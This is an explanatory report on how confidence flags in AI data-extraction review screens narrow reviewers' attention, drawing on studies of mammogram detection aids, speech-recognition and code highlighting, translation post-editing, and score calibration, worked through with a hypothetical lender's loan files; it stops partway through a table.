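Reviewers who check flagged fields and skip the rest may just be using their time well. In the running example, a check finds an error 20% of the time on a flagged field and 0.85% of the time on an unflagged one, so a reviewer who gave both equal care would be ignoring useful information. On this view, the flags are meant to narrow what reviewers check, and some errors get through in exchange for a much faster review.

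This is right but incomplete, because it considers how likely an error is and not how much it would cost. By Lonkar's rule, a $0.50 check that always succeeds is worth making on a flagged field if an error there would cost more than $2.50. On an unflagged field, where one value in 117.5 is wrong, the error would have to cost more than about $59.

In the earlier example, an error in the monthly income costs $200 and an error in the address line costs $5. If both fields have the average error rate for unflagged fields, checking an unflagged income saves an average of $1.70 for $0.50 of work, while checking the address line saves about four cents. It therefore makes sense to skip the address line but not the income.

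The lender has 1,000 files, so about 940 of the incomes would be unflagged if they followed the average. Checking them all would cost $470, find about eight errors and save about $1,600. Reviewers miss some errors even when they check. If a check finds only 60% of them, the break-even loss per error rises from $59 to $98, and the saving on incomes falls to $960, still about twice the cost.

Skipping a field can also make sense for the reviewer even when it is a mistake for the lender. If the employer measures files per hour, the reviewer saves time by not checking the income and loses nothing when it turns out to be wrong months later. Setting flags at a single threshold makes this worse, because they look the same on an income and on an address line.

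People in experiments behave only partly rationally in this sense. It made sense for students to keep checking the gauge when their alarm could miss a failure, but some kept checking it needlessly when a silent alarm guaranteed safety. In some search experiments, people missed what they had been told was most important.

### Missing the important target beside the marked one

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, half of them from the military, searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines hidden in a virtual landscape shown on three walls of a room. For some targets, an arrow showed which way to turn, then became a frame once the target was in view. Tanks always had this cue, soldiers never did, and mines had it half the time.

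A nuclear device also appeared occasionally, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier and never cued. The researchers made it easier to see than the ordinary targets and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else. Participants found it 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier but only 53% when it was near a cued tank. They found nearly all the tanks and soldiers.

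The mines were the ordinary, expected targets, and people found them much faster when they were cued, and about as accurately. Someone who tested the cues only on expected targets would have recommended them and missed their drawback.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence of narrowing. First, tanks and soldiers look different, so the cue wasn't the only thing that changed. Second, the search ended once participants reported a target. The cue led them to the tank quickly, so they had less time to come across the device, and this may be a large part of the explanation. The second weakness also makes the experiment more like document review, because a reviewer who goes straight to a flagged field and then opens the next file has less time to notice anything else.

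In Yeh's later *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), people found the unexpected target beside a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. *Enhancing visual search performance* (2024), a dissertation with three experiments on desktop, augmented-reality and virtual-reality displays, found only a trend towards missing the uncued, high-priority target. It showed more clearly that people followed incorrect cues. The size of the narrowing effect evidently varies between tasks and displays.

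Document review also differs from these searches because a review screen lists every field, while a landscape has no list of places to inspect. Reviewers can work down the list and know when they have finished, which should make it easier to check everything if the screen doesn't encourage them to jump between flags. Studies of highlighted words in transcripts and translations are closer to document review because people also work through those texts in order.

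### What eye tracking adds

*When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) reports where people looked during a search task. CAD software marks suspicious places on an image. In two experiments with 47 people in total, participants searched for a letter T among letter Ls on a noisy background. A simulated system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

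In the first experiment, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. They improved overall performance, but people missed unmarked targets more often than equivalent targets in searches without marks. This is the right comparison for testing whether marks narrow people's search. In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was rather than where to find it. They did not improve performance or clearly increase the number of unmarked targets that people missed.

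In both experiments, people who were shown marks looked at less of the image, but they missed more in only one of the two. Perhaps some of the extra looking people do without marks is wasted.

The mark recall of 75% is a little higher than the hypothetical lender's 60%. But these participants were untrained volunteers looking for one simple shape. A reviewer compares values with a document and has some idea of what they should be. For example, a reviewer knows that few people on an ordinary salary earn 51,000 a month. That knowledge could make some unflagged errors stand out without a deliberate check.

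### Marks on mammograms

Breast screening is a closer match to document review because cancers are about as rare in mammograms as errors are in unflagged fields. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that 0.86% of UK screening mammograms show cancer. In the running example, 0.85% of unflagged values are wrong.

People tend to miss rare things even when nothing is marked. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. It also cites a clinical study in which trained readers missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had added to their normal work. Other clinical studies have found little or no effect of rarity, so it isn't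 certain how strongly the laboratory result applies to professionals.

If it does apply, flags have a side effect even on reviewers who still look at every unflagged field. Errors are less than half as common among the lender's unflagged fields as among all its fields, so these reviewers are searching for something rarer and may become quicker to assume that the next value is fine.

Kunar and colleagues trained people with no medical background to find masses in real mammogram images and simulated the marks that detection software would make. People missed fewer cancers when a mark was correct. When the mark was in the wrong place, they missed a large share of the cancers, more than people who had never used marks. Participants searching for several kinds of mass also raised more false alarms when a mark was wrong.

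The few experiments with professional readers suggest the same. *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 readers who saw 60 cases with the software's marks with 19 other readers who later saw the same cases without marks. Half of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software got wrong. Readers with marks found fewer cancers, and the difference was largest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Some of the difference could come from the readers, because the two groups were different people in separate studies. The overall loss would also be smaller in ordinary work, where the software fails less often.

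*Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments* (Zheng and colleagues, 2001) varied the quality of the marks. Seven radiologists read mammograms without marks and with four sets of marks, which covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and included either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The best marks improved the radiologists' performance, but poorer marks increased the share of abnormalities they missed in unmarked areas. Kunar and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2004 study by Zheng's group, but note that the study had few radiologists and far more cancers than normal screening.

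Zheng's result seems to conflict with those of Yeh and Moher, where less reliable marks did less harm. People can make up for unreliable marks only if they realise the marks are unreliable and have time to search everywhere else, and false marks use up some of that time. A lender shouldn't assume that its reviewers will make up for unreliable flags by checking the unflagged fields more carefully.

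### Never looking, and looking but accepting

A reviewer can miss a wrong income figure because they never compared it with the payslip, or because they compared it and thought it was right. These two causes require different changes to the screen.

In the mammogram experiments, most of the harm probably came from people not looking at the unflagged areas. The researchers chose masses that were easy to recognise when looked at directly. Kunar and colleagues also cite eye-movement research on rare targets, in which most misses happened because people stopped searching before their eyes reached the target. The reduced coverage that Drew and colleagues measured fits this explanation.

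Reviewers can still miss errors they look at directly. In the experiments by Kunar and colleagues, people were also more likely to misidentify a mass they had found if it lay outside the mark. People searching for rare targets also demand stronger evidence before they report one. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss a related problem, in which people look at information that contradicts the automatic system but take in too little of it to notice the contradiction.

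Reviewers probably look at an error and still accept it more often with documents than with these mammograms. A misread digit is like the laboratory masses, because a reviewer who compares 4,260 with the 4,250 on the page will usually see the difference. The year-to-date error is much harder to see, because the extracted figure does appear on the payslip.

If reviewers never look at an unflagged field, the software can require them to. For example, it could keep the file open until they have confirmed the income separately, even when its score is high. If they look but accept a wrong value, another confirmation step adds a click and changes little. A larger crop of the document that includes the column heading would help more, as would a question that makes reviewers use the heading, such as "Is this figure for the month or the year to date?"

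A lender can start to distinguish reviewers who don't look at a value from those who look and accept it by planting known errors in test files and recording whether the reviewer opened the relevant part of the document. If they never opened it, they can't have checked the value. If they opened it and still confirmed the error, they may have looked at the value and accepted it, or looked at something else on the same page. Eye tracking in a small trial would give a better answer.

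### Do warnings help?

The easiest remedy would be to tell reviewers that unflagged values can be wrong. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this in three experiments with simulated mammogram marks.

In the first experiment, 40 people each searched 400 images, half of which contained a mass. The marks correctly highlighted 60% of the masses, the same as the hypothetical lender's flag recall. Another 20% had a mark in the wrong place, and the last 20% had no mark. Half of the participants first read about the benefits of the software, and the other half read that it could cause them to miss cancers, but this mild warning made no difference.

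The second experiment used a stronger warning and told people not to use the marks. These participants missed fewer masses and raised fewer false alarms when a mark was wrong, and they still benefited when it was right. They apparently kept noticing the red boxes but also searched more of the image. The result is encouraging because Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded that instructions can't prevent this kind of bias.

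The third experiment repeated the strong warning with masses in only 10% of the images. The warning again reduced false alarms, but not the number of masses people missed. Because masses were rare, there were fewer misses to compare, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. This is still the most relevant of the three experiments for a lender, whose unflagged errors are more than ten times rarer than the masses were. In all three, people still did worse when the marks were wrong.

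Telling people how accurate the software is may not help either. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* varied the software's accuracy and whether people knew it, using 200 images, 12 of which contained a cancer. People made worse decisions when they knew the accuracy. If a lender accurately tells reviewers that "99% of unflagged values are right", it gives them a good reason to skip those values.

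### Changing when and where the marks appear

Showing the marks later has worked better than warning people about them. In one of Kunar's experiments, some participants saw the marks together with the mammogram, while others searched the image first and then saw the marks. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms. US rules already require radiologists to view the image before they use the software.

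In another experiment, participants could ask to see the marks after their own search, but they did so in only 34% of trials. A button for showing flags might therefore reduce narrowing mainly because few reviewers would use it, and those who didn't would also lose the benefit of the correct flags.

Knowing that marks are coming can also make the first search less thorough. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues (2019) in which people looked at less of an image before the marks appeared than when they expected no marks. They may have relied on the software to catch what they missed. Delaying the marks can therefore work better than showing them at once, but people may still search less than they would without the software.

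For the hypothetical lender, a full first pass without flags would mean 20,000 checks instead of 1,200, or $10,000 instead of $600, and would lose most of the labour the scores are supposed to save. The cost calculation suggests a narrower version in which reviewers first check, without flags, the income and a few other fields where errors are expensive, and then use the flags for the rest.

The design of the unflagged fields may also matter. *The message matters* (2024) replaced the marks on the mammogram with a written message beside it. People still relied on the software too much, so marks that draw the eye to one place aren't the only cause. People missed fewer cancers when a definite message appeared only to warn of a possible cancer than when every image had a message saying whether a cancer was present.

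A review screen should probably leave unflagged fields plain. UiPath and the Thomson Reuters tax tool both colour high-confidence fields green, which many people will read as "already checked". Plain fields avoid giving that impression, although reviewers can still learn to skip them.

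## What highlighting suspect words does to the errors found and missed

In *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, Endo, Ward and Terada (2002) proposed an editor for dictated text that would highlight words with low confidence scores and let the user jump from one to the next. The Thomson Reuters tax tool does the same today with uncertain fields. In later experiments, researchers counted the errors people found inside and outside the highlighted text, so the benefit and harm of flags can be measured separately.

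### More of the marked errors, fewer of the others

Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, had 16 people dictate short paragraphs of news text. The software then hid the original paragraph and showed what it had recognised, and participants clicked on every error they could find. Clicking on a real error corrected it at once, so the experiment measured only how well people found errors. Everyone did 20 paragraphs in plain text and 20 with the doubtful words underlined in red. The underline grew paler as confidence rose and was almost invisible above a score of 0.9.

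Underlining made little difference overall. Participants found 84% of the errors with underlining and 81% without it, and they spent 9.7 seconds per paragraph with it and 9.0 without. Both differences could easily be due to chance. To find out why underlining hadn't helped, the researchers divided the errors into those with a visible underline and those without one.

| Errors | Found in plain text | Found with underlining | *p*-value |
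|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score of 0.9 or below (visible underline) | 81% | 92% | .001 |
| Score above 0.9 (no visible underline) | 82% | 71% | .085 |
| All errors | 81% | 84% | .388 |

The second row is the test for attentional narrowing. In plain text, people found the errors that the recogniser was confident about roughly as often as the other errors.

The fall from 82% to 71% is much less certain than the rise from 81% to 92%. It wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers looked for it only after the overall result showed little or no change. A 95% interval for the change, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from a fall of about 24 points to a rise of about 2. Each participant saw only about 34 errors in each condition, roughly 13 of them without a visible underline, so a fall of 11 points means that the average person missed one or two more words.

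Vertanen and Kristensson think participants probably trusted the underlining and stopped checking the other words. That would fit the eye-tracking evidence that people look at less of a marked image, but the researchers didn't record where participants looked. If participants had stopped after the last underlined word, they should have finished sooner, but they didn't.

An experiment with the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word 2003 gives clearer evidence of harm. In it, 65 students edited a business letter, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker underlined, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct passages that it underlined.

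The researchers divided the students by their scores on the verbal part of a university admissions test. With the checker on, the weaker students corrected more of the underlined errors and caught up with the stronger ones, who found most of these errors without help. But the stronger students left about twice as many of the errors that weren't underlined in the letter uncorrected when the checker was on, and did no better on them than the weaker students. Both groups also introduced errors into more of the correct passages by following the checker's advice.

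False flags should do less harm on a review screen, where the reviewer can check the payslip. The harm to the stronger students is more worrying for a lender, because flags may help its best reviewers only a little and harm them the most.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

A simple rule shows when flags increase the total number of errors found. Suppose they raise the detection rate for flagged errors by *g* percentage points and lower it for unflagged errors by *c* points. If *R* is the flag recall, the overall detection rate changes by

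*Rg* − (1 − *R*)*c*.

Reviewers therefore find more errors in total only when

*R* > *c*/(*c* + *g*).

In the dictation experiment, *g* and *c* were both 11 points, so the break-even recall was 50%. The actual recall was probably a little over 60%, the recall at which detection rates of 92% and 71% average out to 84%. Underlining therefore helped slightly. In the letter experiment, underlining barely helped the stronger students find the underlined errors, so their *g* was close to zero and their break-even recall was close to 100%.

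If reviewers check every flagged field perfectly and skip all the others, flagging breaks even when its recall (the share of errors it flags) equals the share of errors they would have found without flags.

Suppose the hypothetical lender's reviewers check all 20,000 fields on either screen and find errors at the same rates as the people in the dictation experiment.

| Wrong values | Number | Missed without flags | Missed with flags |
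|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In flagged fields | 240 | 45.6 | 19.2 |
| In unflagged fields | 160 | 28.8 | 46.4 |
| Total | 400 | 74.4 | 65.6 |

Flags reduce the number of missed errors from about 74 to 66. But the number missed in unflagged fields rises from about 29 to 46, which raises their share of all missed errors from four in ten to seven in ten. A lender that tested its reviewers only on flagged fields would see misses fall by more than half and would greatly overestimate the benefit.

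Flags save no work in this comparison, because reviewers still check every field. Participants in the dictation experiment also worked no faster with underlining. To save work, reviewers have to skip fields or check them less carefully, and either is likely to increase *c*.

The small overall gain is also uncertain. With *g* at 11 points and recall at 60%, the lender's reviewers would miss more errors with flags than without them if *c* exceeded 16.5 points, which is well within the interval from the dictation experiment. If *c* were 24 points, they would miss 12 more.

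### Errors that cost different amounts

The break-even rule counts every error equally, but a wrong income costs the lender far more than a wrong address line. In the example, flags lead reviewers to catch about 26 more errors in flagged fields and miss about 18 more in unflagged ones. Flags therefore reduce the lender's losses only if the average error in an unflagged field costs less than about one and a half times as much as the average error in a flagged field.

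Unflagged errors could easily be more expensive than that. A faint address line tends to get a low score, while a year-to-date gross pay in clear print can get a high one. Suppose every error is in either an income, at $200 each, or an address line, at $5 each, and that incomes account for 10% of the flagged errors and 20% of the unflagged ones.

| Wrong values | Average cost of an error | Change in missed errors | Change in losses |
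|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In flagged fields | $24.50 | −26.4 | −$647 |
| In unflagged fields | $44.00 | +17.6 | +$774 |
| Total | | −8.8 | +$127 |

Reviewers find about nine more errors with flags, but the lender loses $127 more. If incomes made up the same share of both groups, flags would save money.

This calculation assumes that flags change the detection rate by the same amount in every field. Reviewers who know that incomes are important may keep checking unflagged ones, and the additional missed errors would then be mostly in the address lines. A lender can test this by planting errors in both kinds of field and counting the misses in each.

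### Looking for the loss in code and translations

The loss in unmarked text is hard to find in two later experiments. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers corrected code that Codex, an OpenAI model, had written for three short tasks. Each programmer did one task with plain code, one with highlights on the tokens to which the model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when they corrected the same code.

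With the highlights based on other programmers' edits, participants left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. Without highlights, they left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged. The second figure includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have marked, which people naturally edit more, so the difference may not reflect attentional narrowing.

The published averages allow a rough correction. These highlights covered about 23% of the tokens, and programmers who saw no highlights left 53.5% of those same tokens unchanged. They must therefore have left about 87% of the other tokens unchanged, almost the same share as programmers with highlights. By this estimate, the highlights led people to edit the marked tokens more and did not reduce their edits to the rest.

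One of the tasks also had a fault outside these highlights. The code added an unnecessary zero to every answer, and the highlight marked it. Programmers who deleted the zero passed all the task's tests, but their code still failed in one special case. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted code with that fault, compared with two of the eleven who had no highlights. These numbers are too small to show a difference. The three finished faster, after 6.8 minutes on average instead of 7.5, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that they may have relied too heavily on the highlights.

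The participants in Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, were professional translators. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, half into Italian and half into Dutch. Six worked without highlights. The others saw one of three kinds, with six people in each group:

- highlights from a separate model trained to detect translation errors
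- highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty
- highlights on passages that at least two out of three other translators had changed

Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as swapped numbers and a missing negation, before they produced the highlights. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of these errors, and the three groups with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. The researchers describe this as 16% to 20% more, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative increase is about 40%.

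The uncertainty-based highlights marked all 13 planted errors, so they can't show what happens to unmarked ones. The trained error detector left three of them unmarked in both languages. Averaging the published results for each error gives this comparison:

| Planted errors | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with the detector's highlights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six marked in both languages | 61% | 78% |
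| Four marked in one language | 21% | 52% |
| Three marked in neither language | 39% | 36% |

The fall in the last row is less than one correction out of 18, and the results differed between the three errors. One error added information that wasn't in the original text. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six who saw the detector's highlights did. Those who saw the highlights did slightly better on the other two errors. Narrowing would produce the result for the added information, but a difference of three people on a single error could well be chance.

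The results for edits to unhighlighted text are also mixed. Sarti and colleagues measured how much of this text each group with highlights edited, and how much of the same text the translators without highlights edited. In the Dutch social media posts, translators edited 8% of it with the detector's highlights and 17% without, as narrowing would predict. In the Italian posts, they edited 18% with highlights and 6% without. Each group had only three translators per language, so personal habits could explain much of these differences.

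The planted errors may also make highlights look more helpful than they are. Other translators marked the remaining errors in a random sample of 148 segments, most of them a sentence or two long. The table shows the average number of major errors each group left in this sample.

| Highlights | Major errors left in Italian | Major errors left in Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 19 | 24 |
| From the trained error detector | 28 | 30 |
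| From the model's uncertainty | 42 | 18 |
| From other translators' changes | 6 | 32 |

Before editing, the machine translations contained 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch. In Italian, translators with automatic highlights left more major errors than those without highlights, although they edited more than twice as much text. In Dutch, translators did best with the uncertainty-based highlights and worst with the highlights from other translators. A real effect of the highlights would probably not change this much between two languages.

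Some of these translators told the researchers that when they noticed errors without highlights, they began "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". Professionals who expect to be held responsible for the whole text may be less likely to narrow their attention to the highlighted words than volunteers who click on errors. Loan reviewers could respond in the same way, but only if they notice unflagged errors and have time to check the other fields.

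### What makes people act on a flag

How much flags help with the errors they mark varies just as much. They helped a lot in an experiment reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 120 people a search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and asked them to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. Two groups saw numbers in red if the model had assigned those numbers a probability of 50% or less, and one of these groups also saw the more probable numbers in green.

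In the last of the three tasks, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong number, which the two groups with colours saw in red. It typically gave a car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This is very similar to the year-to-date error, because the figure is real and belongs to the right car but measures the wrong thing. Only 26% of the people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw red and green.

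People who saw colours did better mostly because they searched again. A second search usually returned the right number, so checking was easy and reliable, as it is for a reviewer who has the payslip. But many people ignored the warning. In the last task, 31 people in the two groups that saw colours asked for the complete comparison in their first search, and only 15 of them asked a useful follow-up question.

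The break-even recall would be only 27% if highlighting gained 30 points for flagged errors and lost 11 for unflagged ones. But Spatharioti and colleagues didn't measure the loss, because none of their tasks had a wrong number that the model was confident about. People who had learned that red meant doubtful might have accepted such a number more readily, especially if it was green.

In the code experiment, the benefit depended on which tokens were highlighted. Highlights based on the model's token probabilities didn't make programmers faster or more accurate, and programmers changed the highlighted tokens only slightly more often than they changed the same tokens without highlights. Many of these highlights marked correct code. A model has many reasonable choices when it names a function, so any particular name has a low probability even if it is correct. An employer's name on a payslip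 could get a low score in the same way, because the software can write "Ltd" or "Limited".

The highlights based on other programmers' edits worked better. People finished in 8.6 minutes with them, compared with 9.6 minutes with the probability highlights and 9.3 with none, though only the difference from the probability highlights was clearly significant. Their code passed 50% of the tests, compared with 30% with the probability highlights and 38% with none, but these differences could be due to chance. Since the edit-based highlights came from people who had corrected the same code, they show what very good flags might achieve. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training a model on large records of programmers' edits to predict which edits new code will need. A lender already collects similar records each time a reviewer corrects a field.

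A flag may also help more if it makes the error easier to notice. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), 48 people dictated sentences, heard a synthetic voice read back what the software had recognised, and judged whether it contained an error. They were right 80% of the time when the voice read at normal speed, and 85% when it slowed down for low-confidence sentences. Keeping the normal speed but playing a warning beep before those sentences resulted in 79% accuracy, and slowing down every sentence resulted in 76%.

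Only the difference between slowing the doubtful sentences and slowing all of them was statistically significant. Still, it makes sense that slower speech would help more than a beep, because it gives people a better chance of hearing the wrong word. On a review screen, a flag could likewise open the larger crop of the payslip instead of only turning the field yellow.

### Raising recall with more flags

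A lender whose flag recall is below the break-even point could raise its confidence threshold and flag more fields. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested a similar change with 36 people who corrected German transcripts while listening to recordings they could not replay. Each person corrected one transcript without highlights, one with about 4% of the words underlined, and one in which a higher threshold underlined 13% to 21% of the words.

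Participants reduced the error rate by 47% without underlining, 48% with a few underlined words and 45% with many. Differences this small could be due to chance. Time pressure may have hidden some of the effect, because people struggling to keep up with the audio can't do much about a doubtful word.

When few words were underlined, the odds that people would edit an error were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. This figure compares different errors on the same screen, so it can't show whether underlining led people to edit more of the underlined errors or fewer of the rest. When many words were underlined, people were not clearly more likely to edit the underlined errors than the others. Of the 16 people who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating and seven said they had started to ignore it.

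The break-even rule treats *g* and *c* as fixed, but this experiment suggests that *g* shrinks as more flags are added. The extra flags fall mostly on correct values, and people pay less attention to every flag. A lender can therefore raise its flag recall and still find no more errors. If people ignore the flags, *c* should shrink too, and the screen works much like one without flags.

Kuhn and colleagues also measured how many errors confidence scores can catch by running 90 English recordings through nine current speech recognition systems. For each transcript, they used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall, which can't be known in advance. Even then, average flag recall was 36% to 64%, and precision was 41% to 55%.

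If *g* and *c* were equal, as in the dictation experiment, highlights would reduce the number of missed errors with five of the nine systems and increase it with two. They would make no difference to the total with the other two, which had a recall of 50%. With the lender's 400 errors and changes of 11 points, reviewers would miss 12 more errors using the system with the lowest recall and 12 fewer using the one with the highest. Either change is only 3% of the errors, so it isn't surprising that an experiment with 36 people found no effect.

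These recall figures are slightly too high because they exclude words that the systems left out. A missing word has no score, so no threshold can flag it. Document extraction has the same problem when the software leaves a transaction out of a bank statement, because a reviewer who looks only at the extracted values has no entry to check for it.

### Checking extracted values without flags

The experiment closest to field review had no confidence scores or flags. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a proposed value for one year and category of emissions, which participants marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the proposed values, basing the errors on the kinds of mistakes a language model had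 made on similar tables.

Everyone checked ten values, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which were wrong. People noticed some types of error much more often than others.

| Error in the proposed value | Share of people who noticed it |
|---|---:|
| Wrong characters, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A value that broke the rules for what to include | 31% |

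The first figure is almost the same as the 81% and 82% that people found in plain dictated text, so those were reasonable rates to use for the lender's misread characters. The second type resembles the year-to-date error. The third type would include accepting an income that contains a one-off bonus because the reviewer doesn't know that the lender excludes bonuses.

Errors of the third type could matter more to a lender than the harm from flags. Suppose 40 of the lender's 160 unflagged errors are of this type. Reviewers would miss about 28 of those 40 on a plain screen, while flags would make them miss only about 18 more errors across all 160. Closer attention would help little with the 28, because people can check a value carefully without knowing the rule. Each screen in the experiment listed the rules below the question, and people spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven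 tables.

These detection rates may be too high for ordinary loan files, where only about 2% of fields are wrong, because more than half of the values in this study were wrong. They may be too low for trained reviewers, since the participants were members of the public paid to do online tasks. Beck and colleagues also had no group that read the tables without a proposed value, so they couldn't measure how much the AI's suggestion itself influenced people.

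Neither the chance of a bonus nor early exposure to errors clearly made people more careful. Half of the participants could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the others. People whose first three values were all wrong were no more likely to notice later errors than people whose first three were all right. A short training session with obvious mistakes may therefore not be enough to keep reviewers alert.

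People's general attitude to AI made more of a difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Sceptics found more errors than people with a more favourable view, but also rejected more correct values. According to the later version of *Bias in the Loop* in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, attitude predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. A lender that compares screens with and without flags should therefore have the same reviewers use both, or randomly assign each reviewer to one, so that a few enthusiasts in one group don't distort the result.

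Participants also let more errors through when they had to type corrections. Half of them only had to mark a value as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right one. Those who had to type rejected fewer incorrect values but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. On most review screens, correcting a value also takes more effort than accepting it, because a reviewer can accept with one key but has to type a correction. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person decide whether each value is right and another enter the corrections.

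## Calibration and confidently wrong values

A lender that wants its flags to catch more errors can look for confidence scores with better calibration or better discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed accuracy, and discrimination is how well they separate right values from wrong ones. Flags depend mostly on discrimination. Calibration matters when someone reads the score or uses it to choose a threshold.

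### Two measures of a good score

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *s*,

P(value is right | score = *s*) = *s*.

Few datasets have enough values at each exact score to check this. Researchers therefore sort the scores into bands and compare the average score in each band with the share of values that are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of values in each band:

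ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *n*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − average score<sub>b</sub>|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 values have an average score of 0.95 and 90% of them are correct, while the other 400 have an average score of 0.70 and 75% of them are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.05. The scores are too high in the first group and too low in the second, but the ECE depends only on the size of each gap, not its direction.

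The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, which counts a tie between a right value and a wrong one as half:

AUROC = P(right value scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Only the order of the scores matters here, so halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged and ruin the calibration.

Three invented extractors show how far apart the two measures can be. Each reads the hypothetical lender's 20,000 fields and gets 400 wrong.

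| How the extractor scores values | ECE | AUROC | Wrong values it can flag |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.98 for every value | 0 | 0.50 | All or none |
| 0.60 for right values, 0.40 for wrong ones | 0.40 | 1.00 | 400, with no false flags |
| 0.80 for 1,200 values, 0.9915 for the rest | 0 | 0.78 | 240, with 960 false flags |

The first extractor is perfectly calibrated, because it scores every field at 98% and 98% of its values are right. But its scores are useless for flagging, since any threshold flags either every field or none. The second extractor is badly calibrated, since values it scores at 60% are always right, but flagging fields that score below 50% catches every error.

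The third extractor, which produces the flags in the running example, is perfectly calibrated but still leaves 160 confidently wrong values. The lender can use well-calibrated scores to estimate how many errors are in the unflagged fields, but needs better discrimination or more flags to reduce that number.

### Good rankings with misleading numbers

Kumar's test on invoice fields, of which GPT-4o got 73% right, also measured how well calibrated each score was.

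| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average token probability | 0.71 | 0.245 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.69 | 0.163 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.74 | 0.075 |
| Kumar's combined score | 0.93 | 0.199 |
| Combined score after recalibration | 0.93 | 0.034 |

Agreement over five runs was much better calibrated than the other two simple scores, but it ranked values only slightly better. The combined score ranked them far better than any simple score, yet its numbers were off by about 20 percentage points on average.

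Kumar then recalibrated the combined score with isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to replace each score with a more accurate one and never reverses the order of two scores. The ECE fell by more than four fifths, and the AUROC hardly changed.

This kind of recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, so it barely changes which fields a lender can flag. If a score of 0.62 becomes 0.91, the lender can move its threshold from 0.62 to 0.91 and flag the same fields as before. The benefit is that reviewers can read the new score as the probability that a value is correct, and Lonkar's cost rule can use it. Recalibrating each field separately can also improve the flags, because it can change the order, for example by putting a gross pay below an address line that had the same original score.

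Some confidence scores aren't meant to be probabilities. Goh and Mueller call theirs "trustworthiness scores", partly because they care about detecting errors and not about calibration. In one step of their method, a language model lists the fields it doubts. Those fields get 0.1 and the rest get 0.9, and the method averages these numbers with scores from other steps. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.9 therefore shouldn't conclude that one in ten values with that score is wrong.

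### Averages that hide a bad field

Suppose the lender's software gives 1,000 incomes and 1,000 address lines a score of 0.95 each. It gets 910 of the incomes and 990 of the address lines right, or 95% overall, so the ECE is zero. But anyone who trusted the score would expect 50 wrong incomes, and there are 90. If a wrong income costs $200 and a wrong address line costs $5, the expected loss is $10,250, but the actual loss is $18,050.

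Accuracy can vary widely between fields. In the ultrasound study by Li and colleagues, the best model got 97.3% of dates right but only 77.3% of category fields, so giving every field the same confidence score would have made the score too low for dates and too high for categories. The model also got fewer than 65% of fields right in a few reports, often ones with an unusual format. Kumar found a similar difference between fields in his combined score, which was well calibrated for numbers but overconfident for free text.

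The type of document can matter more than the type of field. Harikrishnan and colleagues fitted their scores on invoices and assorted business pages, then applied them to two kinds of form that were not in the fitting data.

| Documents | Values right | AUROC | ECE | Values scored 0.9 or more | Right among those |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
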